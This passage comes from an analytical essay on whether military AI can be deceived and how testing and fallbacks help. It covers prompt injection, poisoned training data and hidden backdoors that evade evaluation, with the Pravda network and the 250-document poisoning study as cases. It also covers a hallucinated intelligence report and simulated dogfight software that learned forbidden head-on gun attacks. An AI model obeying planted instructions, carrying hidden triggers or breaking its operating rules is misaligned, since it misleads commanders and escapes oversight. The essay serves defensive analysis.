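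A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade was more modest than the pamphlets, telling Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That fits with the large gains CSIS reported if they come mostly from new pilots and heavy jamming, where human control works poorly. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025, so even a careful army would have had few combat results to count before then.

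Chivers also watched one of NORDA's own demonstrations, in which an SUV drove evasively along farm tracks for half an hour. Once locked on, a drone dived at it repeatedly, and the driver could not shake it off. The demonstration took place in daylight, with a lone SUV and no wires or branches in the way. The driver had a radio but no smoke grenades, tarpaulin or identical SUV to use as a decoy.

### A few days with inventive soldiers

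For most of the failures described here, a better test would have cost almost nothing. It would give soldiers who did not build the system a few days, ordinary materials and permission to use any trick they can think of. If each trick has a one-in-five chance of beating the system, ten independent tricks have an 89 percent chance of including at least one that works. Such a test would not reliably measure how often any single trick works, but a commander who learns that a cardboard box can beat the system can then ask for that measurement.

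The earlier model of testing time counted each month of delay as a loss of 0.3, so a three-day test would lose about 0.03. With an 80 percent chance of exploitation, the test would be worth the delay if it cut the chance of a serious flaw from 60 percent to 59.8 percent. In wartime, when the loss from delay is four times higher, it would have to cut the chance to about 59.3 percent. People who oppose months of trials because they want speed have no obvious reason to oppose a three-day test.

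The soldiers should attack each stage separately, because paint may disrupt the search and smoke the final approach, and a single hit rate would combine the two effects. Real vehicles and decoys should stand side by side so that testers can measure both r and d. The operator should also take part, with the link jammed some of the time, since a decoy often has to fool a person as well as the AI. A skilled pilot without AI should fly against the same tricks. If the pilot does worse, the AI drone is still the better weapon, and users can learn from the comparison when to take back the controls.

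Some deceptions have to be tested outdoors. To check whether tires laid on a parked aircraft defeat a missile's heat seeker, testers must fly the seeker past a real aircraft with and without the tires, on a cold morning and again on a hot afternoon. Test vehicles should look like the enemy's rather than the Army's own, and their engines should be running. These tests take money and flying hours, but they cost far less than learning the answer in combat over Engels air base.

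## Corrupted data and hidden instructions against decision-support systems

Stripes, tarpaulins and cardboard boxes affect only software that processes camera images. To mislead a decision-support system, a rival has to change its inputs or its training data. The field evidence for the third premise is thinner for these systems than for drones. The closest thing to a wartime case is a false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, and the rival apparently played no part in it.

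### Three ways to mislead a system that reads

The oldest method is to put false information where the system will collect it, such as a forged cargo manifest or an invented eyewitness post. The software may then work as designed and still give a wrong answer. Governments already pay for answers from such software. According to Fortune (2024), the contractor Rhombus Power says it alerts government customers, whom it declines to name, to imminent North Korean missile launches.

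A rival can also plant instructions in a document. A language model receives its user's question and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from the material to be analyzed. If an intercepted letter contains a sentence telling the reader to describe a convoy as harmless, a model may do so, whereas a human analyst will find the sentence odd and start to doubt the letter.

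Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds documents to a model's training text so that the model later misbehaves, often only in response to a particular trigger phrase. Security researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor.

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argued that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error and miscalculation. That is a fair description of false information, since armies forged documents long before they had computers. It fits planted instructions and backdoors less well, because a forged document could not make a human analyst follow instructions hidden in it. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) attributes the difference to these systems' opaque internal workings and to the role of data and statistical learning in shaping their behavior.

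### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to place false claims where language models will find them is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unconnected with the Russian newspaper of that name. Nearly all their content is republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) noted that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

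Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives about 6,000 a day for that year and a later peak of 23,000. The researchers may have counted different sites, but either figure is far more than any person would read.

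The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in February 2025 that chatbots were the intended audience and called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. NewsGuard had asked about claims the network was spreading, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower.

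It is also unclear how the claims got into the answers. A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or found it while searching the web. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) names training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard as describing an attack on "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. A military can restrict its system's web searches to chosen sites in an afternoon, but it needs more training to remove something the model has learned.

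Republishing is effective because it makes one source look like many. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain ship carries weapons parts, and that any one report of such a cargo is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. After n independent reports, the odds are

odds = (1/99)·10ⁿ

One report raises the probability to about 9 percent, and three independent reports raise it to 91 percent. If the three are copies of one original, the probability should stay at about 9 percent. A system that counts documents without tracing their sources will be badly overconfident, and a rival can easily produce copies.

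Planted text should have the most influence on subjects that few people write about, because little on the web contradicts it. Many military questions concern such subjects. Thousands of reliable pages describe the causes of a major war, but there may be none about a particular freighter or a bridge near a small village.

### Resistance to planted instructions

Developers train models to disregard instructions that arrive inside documents. This helps, but a resistance score is an average over the attacks testers happened to try, so a high score doesn't rule out an attack they missed. The repaired version of the Go program KataGo beat the old attacker every time, then lost every game to a new one. A rival can privately test wording on the public version of a commercial model until it finds some that works.

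An attacker can also improve the odds by planting more documents. If each document has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95 percent. If better training cuts the chance per document to 0.1 percent, the chance for all 300 falls to 26 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they would not be if the rival used the same wording 300 times. A batch of strange documents might also alert a human reader, who could then warn everyone else. In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, this attack has low stealth, which gives a rival reason to save it for something important.

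The harm from a successful attack depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can produce a bad summary, but an agent that can search other databases, send messages or change a target list can do more damage. The Department of War's Agent Network project is meant to produce agents for battle management. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore reduces the damage even when nobody knows how to make the model resist every hidden instruction.

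### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant in the training data to poison a language model. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text. For the largest model in this study, 0.1 percent would have been about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used.

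The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

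Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and to produce gibberish after it. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

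With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop that did not weaken the attack.

Gibberish is the least useful output a rival could cause in a decision-support system. Like jamming, it denies the user an answer, and the user notices at once. A model that called a missile unit a supply convoy whenever a certain phrase appeared would be far more dangerous, but nobody in this study tried to build one.

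Smaller experiments by the same team came somewhat closer. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they further trained a finished chat model to answer harmful requests, which it normally refused, when the trigger followed them. In both, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the models in military use have many more parameters than any the team trained.

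A second difficulty is that if a backdoor's trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, no clean document counteracts the poisoned ones. A rival who wants a model to give false information about a real airfield has to outweigh all the accurate text about that airfield, and the number of documents needed might well grow with the size of the training data. The figure of 250 is therefore weak evidence about networks like Pravda, even though Pravda publishes that many articles in less than an hour on a busy day.

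The study should worry testers because the backdoors stayed well hidden. In the later experiments, the models behaved normally without the trigger, and mostly did so even after a phrase that resembled it. Souly and colleagues pointed out that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason. A tester who asks 10,000 ordinary questions will probably never type the trigger. Training a replacement model may not remove the problem, because the planted pages may still be on the web.

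### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN published the story on September 18, 2026, and many people now cite it as a warning about military AI. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the accounts that soon appeared in Singapore, India, Israel and Romania all credit CNN.

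The fullest retelling is Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. (Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes these details to all four sources, so the retellings had already begun to differ.)

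Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's request for comment.

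None of these accounts mentions deception. They attribute the mistake to the chatbot's reading of the intelligence, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* called it a hallucination, meaning something the model made up. One of CNN's sources said it was not an isolated case, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. On the public evidence, the incident was an accident, and citing it as an example of what China can do to American AI goes too far.

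The incident shows that one wrong statement from a model could get past an analyst and several headquarters and put aircraft in the air. Causing such an error on purpose would be much harder than waiting for an accident, because a rival would have to produce it at a useful time and about a useful subject without knowing what the analyst was going to ask. Senator Gallego's worry about rivals who provoke incidents also applies here, since a government that tricked American forces into boarding a harmless ship would embarrass the United States without firing a shot.

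### Credibility, escalation, trust and attribution

A RAND Europe report for the British foreign ministry, dated September 29, 2026, examines how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure may affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, and recommends ways to make such attacks less likely and less harmful. The researchers expected the consequences to grow as governments rely more on AI for decisions. The ship is a useful example of all four effects, although no attack took place.

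The most obvious danger was that a boarding could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. If American forces had searched the ship and found nothing, other governments would also have had good reason to doubt the next American claim about a secret cargo, even a true one.

Trust could suffer inside the military too, since officers who have heard about the ship may ignore a correct warning from the same chatbot. A rival could exploit this by planting a few obvious falsehoods that it expects the Americans to catch, so that commanders doubt a system that usually works. This would take much less precision than steering a particular decision.

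Attribution may be the hardest problem, because a false report caused by an attack can look just like one caused by an ordinary error. Suppose a command discovers 51 false AI-assisted reports in a year, one of which was planted by a rival. An investigator who examines any one of them should put the chance of an attack at about 2 percent, and will probably not pursue it. If better testing had cut the ordinary errors from 50 to 5, the chance would be about 17 percent, which is worth an investigation. Frequent accidents therefore make a rival's attacks harder to identify. A government could also make the opposite mistake and start a crisis by blaming China for an error made by its own chatbot.

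### Classified networks and human checks

Classified networks have no open connection to the internet, so a rival cannot simply send documents to them. Their users hold security clearances, and an analyst and a commander stand between the model's answer and any use of force. These safeguards offer real protection, but how much depends on how the false information gets in.

| What goes wrong | Where it enters | Does a closed network stop it? | Does rereading the source expose it? |
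|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own error | In the answer | No | Yes |
| False information | In collected material | Only if nobody brings in outside material | No; an independent source might |
| Planted instructions | In collected material | Only if nobody brings in outside material | Usually, if the reader sees the full text |
| Poisoned training data | Before the model reaches the network | No | It exposes the false answer but not its cause |

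An intelligence system needs outside data to be useful, and in the ship case the chatbot drew on open sources as well as secret ones. Signals intelligence comes from the rival's own transmissions, which the rival can fake. A commercial model has usually been trained on the public web long before anyone installs it on a secret network. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

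A closed network is better at limiting what an attack achieves. A planted instruction can't make the model send secrets to a rival if the model has no outside connection. The rival also can't see whether its documents reached the model or what the model did with them, so it can't adjust its method as the Go attacker did.

Human checks did work in the ship case, though only at the last moment. That kind of mistake is fairly easy to catch, because the chatbot had apparently misread its material and someone could compare its answer with the source. If China had forged the manifest, the same comparison would have confirmed the report. The officials also looked closely because armed people were about to board a foreign ship. A false report that persuaded a commander to do nothing, such as one describing a missile unit as a supply convoy, might never have been checked.

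People miss things even without AI. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, from The Decoder, describes a campaign in which the military reportedly used AI at scale to select targets. Investigators of a strike on an Iranian school during that campaign found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed. Reviewers who trust the AI will miss even more. CNN's sources said that no common standard exists for checking what these tools produce, so the rigor of human review varies between offices.

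A rival would find it very hard to make a classified system give one particular wrong answer at a chosen moment. Its chances are better if it only wants to plant a plausible falsehood on an obscure subject or make analysts distrust their tools, since neither requires it to see inside the network. Experiments show that poisoned training data can give a model a hidden trigger, but there is no public evidence that any state has put one into a model that a military uses.

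## How reliance on a fragile system creates the weakness

The first three premises concern a rival's ability to make military AI fail. The fourth is that such a failure does serious harm because the force has come to rely on the system. A force can use a system every hour and still manage well when it fails, so heavy use does not prove reliance.

### What dependence measures

Dependence is how much worse off a force is when a system fails than if it had never adopted the system. Let W₀ be what the force could do if it had never adopted the system, W₁ what it does while the system works, and W₂ what it does when the system fails. In the earlier model of testing time,

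B = W₁ − W₀ and L = W₀ − W₂

so L is the force's dependence. The drop that commanders notice on the day of the failure is B + L, which includes an advantage they would not have had without the system.

Suppose two forces each planned 100 strikes a day with 200 staff, then adopted the same AI tool and now plan 400. One kept its planners and their procedures. The other kept 20 planners and moved 180 to different work. The tool then fails for a day.

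| | Kept its planners | Dissolved its planning staff |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes planned per day before adoption | 100 | 100 |
| With the tool | 400 | 400 |
| On the day the tool fails | 90 | 10 |
| Drop from the day before | 310 | 390 |
| Dependence | 10 | 90 |

The second force is nine times as dependent as the first, although the drops look similar. The second force may still have been right to adopt the tool. Over 100 days with one failure, it plans 39,610 strikes, compared with 10,000 if it had never adopted the tool, and its 180 former planners do other useful work.

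But a rival that causes the failure can choose the day. The second force would have done better without the tool if that day matters more than 330 ordinary days combined, and the first if it matters more than 2,970. The opening day of an invasion might matter as much as 330 ordinary days, but few other days would.

L can also include harm from a system that keeps running but gives false answers. Planners who don't know the tool has failed will act on its output, and the first force's spare staff can't help until someone notices.

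### Lost skills and a faster tempo

A military becomes more dependent on an AI system as its old way of working disappears. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and identifying targets. With it, twenty people matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than two thousand used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the software failed, twenty people would be too few to do the work the old way.

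GPS has had longer than military AI to erode the skills it replaces. The U.S. Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly because it feared an enemy would interfere with GPS. It could revive the skill because some people still knew it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly targeting staff lose their skills.

Military planners also come to assume the new speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That was more than double the tempo of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Commanders who expect that pace will arrange aircraft, fuel and munitions to suit it. If the software fails early in a campaign, much of this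 will sit idle.

A reserve of planners for such a campaign might not need many people. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At the old rate, about 240 planners could have sustained the campaign's average pace, and about 700 the first day's. Sankar sells the software and has reason to make the old method look slow, but the Iraq cell of two thousand suggests that the true number could be higher. Even two thousand is a small share of the American armed forces, though they would have to keep practicing.

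### Deferring to the machine

Operators may also stop checking a system that is usually right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Either an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

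People least familiar with AI had a 19 percent chance of switching their answers after AI advice, compared with 29 percent for people with moderate familiarity and 22 percent for the most familiar. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. But a military that has just given a chatbot to more than a million people probably has many moderately familiar users.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2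 percent for the comparison group.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is doubtful. It is supposed to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 percent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice, nearly the same as the 1,592 the paper counts. The reported rejection rate therefore probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

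The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but the comparison has limits. No lives depended on the answers in either group. The cadets also volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did, and scored 77 percent in practice rounds, compared with the public's 52 percent. The difference in error rates remained after adjustment for practice scores.

Both studies probably understate deference in a real headquarters, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while an officer reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's answer first. Officers also have little time to review each target. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each target would get about 14 minutes at 1,000 targets a day and about three minutes at 5,000 a day, a pace that Kane and Chaudhry say Maven has since reached.

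Testing can increase deference. The cadets switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a source with "extensive testing and training", but after only 4.6 percent from one that was still in testing. Deferring more to a tested source is sensible, but it raises the harm from any flaw the testers missed. If testing cuts the chance of a serious flaw by a third, and a good test report doubles how often officers accept a wrong answer, the expected harm from wrong answers rises by a third. Officers would also accept more right answers, so the testing could still be worthwhile, but the testers have to state in the report what they did not test.

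A long record of success has a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more such errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A rival who saves an attack for a major war would therefore use it when the system's users were least suspicious.

Deference to automated systems has already contributed to deaths without any enemy involvement. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to the organization's usual practice of leaving the automatic settings on. Distrust can also lead to deaths, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues.

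The cause of the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran campaign is still disputed. According to Clubic, Bloomberg reported that the strike killed at least 123 children and that Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. Sankar called that account inaccurate and thought human error was likely. The two explanations may not conflict, because trusting the software too much would be a human error. Palantir has since added AI agents to check one step of the process, which will help only if they don't make the same mistakes as the AI they are checking.

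### Losing a satellite link

Satellite links offer better evidence than AI of what happens when a military suddenly loses a system it relies on, because people have recorded the effects of satellite outages. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels adrift off California for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes it as one of several disruptions to Navy tests. The Navy intended the vessels for a possible conflict with China. An hour adrift during a trial delays the work, but within range of Chinese missiles it could mean losing all 24 vessels.

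Starlink has nearly 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would struggle to shoot down enough of them to disrupt service. Buying from this one network protects the Navy against that attack but exposes it to any fault or decision that affects the whole network.

Ukraine experienced the second danger in October 2026. PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) reported that Ukraine had partly lost access to Starshield, the Pentagon-funded military service that SpaceX operates. Ukrainian officials said that terminals stopped working when they moved at 100 miles an hour or faster. Elon Musk later said he had ordered the restriction because Ukraine was using the service for offensive strikes, though a defense ministry insider disputed his account.

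One Ukrainian unit had dozens of drones in flight when the limit took effect. Many lost video and crashed, costing the unit more than $1 million, and it stopped operations for three days, according to Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'* (2026). The effect on national air defense was small, however. Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent between October 14 and 24, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis cited in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026).

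About 13 percent more of these drones still got through, though the period is too short to rule out chance. Ukraine could also use fighter jets to shoot down drones, which is expensive and dangerous for the pilots. A national average can therefore look reassuring while individual units are in serious trouble.

Under the definition of dependence, the unit suffered two kinds of loss. Without satellite links it would probably have flown few long-range strikes, so the three lost days were mostly a lost benefit and count toward B. The drones that crashed would not have been lost without the links, so they count toward L. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that Ukraine has almost no substitute for Starshield, because radio and mobile networks are expensive, slow to respond and hard to expand. The lack of a substitute makes the service very valuable, but does not by itself show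 that Ukraine would have been better off without it.

Ukraine's GPS-guided artillery shells are an even clearer case of a system that was highly valuable but not heavily relied on. Gunners had kept firing ordinary shells throughout, so when jamming disrupted the guided ones, they lost accuracy but could still fight.

### Seven months to replace Claude

When many units share one model, anything that removes the model affects them all. In February 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department had insisted on "all lawful purposes". On February 27, a day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk.

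The department missed the deadline. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, after a little over seven months. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven.

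Michael and Sankar both say the change did no harm. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Both men have a stake in the change looking smooth, and neither gave figures. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote both experiments on deference, told the BBC that the delay showed these tools are "not just plug and play". Some of the delay may have come from reluctance rather than difficulty, since a former senior official described concern inside the government about moving to other companies' tools.

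The dispute shows how long replacing a model can take but provides little evidence about the effects of a sudden loss, because the department kept using Claude while it prepared the successors. A rival would give no warning, so if the department discovered that a rival could reliably mislead the model inside Maven, it would have to choose between using a compromised model for months and working without a model.

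Michael sensibly concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute. On May 1 the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This should make another company's withdrawal or outage much easier to handle. But if all eight models reach their users through Maven, Palantir's platform is still a single point of failure.

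Extra suppliers protect less well against attack. The Go programs described earlier came from different developers but shared a flaw, and language models trained on much of the same web text may also share flaws. Extra suppliers also need extra testing, and Kane and Chaudhry noted that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, testers would face a new one about every eleven days.

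### Relying less instead of testing more

Anyone who wants AI fielded quickly can answer that a force chooses how much it relies on the system. By keeping its old staff, buying a second radio link and practicing without the system, a force can lower L without testing the AI any longer. In the model, this is a strong answer.

Suppose a fallback cuts L to 2. The table compares this fallback with testing, using the earlier values of B = 10, q0 = 0.6, k = 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of exploitation. The comparison leaves out the cost of maintaining the fallback.

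| Situation | Neither | Best length of testing, no fallback | Fallback, no testing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10, monthly cost of delay 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| L = 50, monthly cost of delay 0.3 | −18.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| L = 10, monthly cost of delay 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

When delay is very harmful, as in the last row, a fallback is worth far more than testing, and once the force has one, no further testing justifies the delay. When a whole force relies on the system, as in the second row, a fallback alone does as well as nearly 15 months of testing. In the first row testing does better, because a fallback saves the force from disaster but does not make the AI work. Even with a free and perfect fallback (L at zero), the untested system would be worth only 5.2.

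These results assume that users know when to switch to the fallback. Users notice when a satellite link drops, but a targeting tool can give wrong results while appearing to work. If users noticed only half of the failures, the fallback without testing would be worth 2.3 in the first row and −7.3 in the second, far less than testing. Fallbacks are therefore a good substitute for testing against jamming and outages, but a poor one against deception.

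A fallback can help detect deception if the old staff work alongside the AI. Suppose a rival has corrupted 20 of a day's 1,000 targets, and each day planners rework a random 50 by the old method without seeing the AI's answers. The sample has a 64 percent chance of including at least one corrupted target. At Sankar's old rate, reworking 50 targets a day would take about 35 people, and they would keep their skills.

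The benefit a force gives up by keeping a fallback depends on why it adopted the system. If it wanted speed, it can keep its old planners as a backup and still plan 400 strikes a day, at the cost of their salaries. If it wanted to do without those planners, keeping them cancels most of the gain, and an army short of people may have none to keep.

The choice is also less free than it sounds, because a military can become dependent without anyone deciding to. One official told Vincent about barring staff from the office unless they had put their work through AI at least once, to make them learn. Hegseth's strategy ties future funding to usage. Annett and Giordano (2026) warned in an opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, that AI brings "systemic dependencies" on data, models and infrastructure, and that competition makes institutions less patient with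 careful evaluation. Rivalry can therefore raise L. In war, a commander who worked at the old pace to stay independent would lose the advantage the system was meant to give.

Regular drills without the system are the least disruptive remedy. In the two-force example, the first force would lose about 2.6 percent of its planned strikes by going without the tool one day a month, and almost nothing in peacetime. It could also measure its dependence by comparing the drill's results with its records from before adoption. A force that managed 90 strikes would know that its fallback worked, while one that managed 10 would have time to rehire.

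Uncrewed vessels are a harder case, because putting a crew aboard in case the satellite link fails would defeat the purpose of building them. The fallback has to be a second link, or software that keeps the vessel safe until the first link returns. The Navy can only find out whether either works by cutting the first link in a trial.

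## What testing can find and fix before the rival does

Deliberately cutting a vessel's satellite link in a trial is a simple example of adversarial testing. The argument's fifth premise is that such testing lets developers find and fix enough flaws before a rival can exploit them. This is probably true of many flaws, but showing that a system is weak takes far less work than showing that it is strong, and some flaws have no good fix.

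### What a red team needs

A red team is a useful stand-in for a rival only if it has about the same access and resources. For an attack drone that will come down on enemy ground, the team should get the drone and its software, since enemy engineers could recover both from the wreck. For a decision-support system on a closed network, it should get the public version of the underlying model and a way to plant documents, but no login. A team with too little access will miss attacks that the rival could carry out, while one with too much will report attacks that no rival could.

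The team should also report how hard it tried. "Four people with a captured copy found no working attack in six weeks" is much more useful to a commander than "passed red-teaming".

Even the fuller statement gives limited assurance that a rival will fail. Suppose a team of a given skill finds working attacks at a steady average rate. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if the team finds nothing in T weeks, the rate is at most 3/T per week, with 95 percent confidence. After six empty weeks, the rate could still be one attack every two weeks, and an equally skilled rival with a year to spend would almost certainly succeed. To show that the rival had at most a 10 percent chance of success in a year, the team would need about 1,480 empty weeks, or 28 years of work. Several teams can share that work, and computers can do some of the searching, but few programs could pay for that much testing.

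### Automated attacks

Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, automated part of the search for weaknesses in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They applied 12 attack methods to each of 832 questions about scenes such as road traffic and robot arms, then tested 13 models on the resulting 9,984 cases. They prepared each attack using other models, without access to the target's internal workings, and had only one try. A rival who had never had access to the system would be in a similar position.

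| Attack | Wrong answers, average of 13 models | Rise over no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | |
| Calculated pattern confined to certain regions of the scene | 33.0% | 0.1 points |
| Second picture blended in, with no calculation | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| Misleading text supplied as an extra picture | 49.4% | 16.5 points |
| Most effective calculated change to the picture | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
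| Instructions added to the question | 64.8% | 31.9 points |

Lou and colleagues reported only the middle column for the attacks, as "attack success rates", which apparently include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Of these methods, the confined pattern is the closest to something an army could paint on a vehicle. It seems to have had no effect, since its success rate is within three points of the ordinary error rate for every model. Crudely blending in a second picture had more than half the effect of the best calculated change. As with the decals on trucks, testers can't judge a calculated attack without also measuring the effect of an uncalculated change.

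Adding instructions did the most harm, but the attacker has to control the question, which a rival outside the network normally can't. Larger models were no more resistant, so buying a bigger release won't fix the problem. With added instructions, a 122-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

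A saved collection of attacks is useful after an update. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the Air Force wrote that anyone who retrains a model in the field must do regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse. The committee warned that new data can reduce a model's performance if an enemy has corrupted it, especially if nobody notices. Rerunning old attacks takes little effort, but each significant update also needs a search for new ones, because the defended versions of KataGo beat old attacks easily and lost to new ones.

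### Trials of the whole system

The Department of Defense guidebook covers tests of the training data, the model and the system that contains the model. The National Academies committee thought that putting a model into a weapon or decision-support system brings "formidable new complexities" beyond the difficulty of testing the model alone. DARPA's dogfighting trials are an example of these complexities.

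In August 2020 eight teams entered software pilots in a DARPA competition of simulated dogfights. Heron Systems, a small company, won, and its software then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The software had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards they earn. The simulation gave it its opponent's exact position at every moment, which real sensors can't guarantee. It also relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide.

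DARPA later put software pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard who could take back control. According to Josh Wallin, the safety pilots kept switching the software off because of the same maneuvers that had impressed people in simulation. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) makes the more general point that tactics learned in training can improve performance and still hinder adoption if developers ignore the concerns of testers and operators. The simulation rewarded winning but could not measure whether a person in the cockpit would let the software keep flying.

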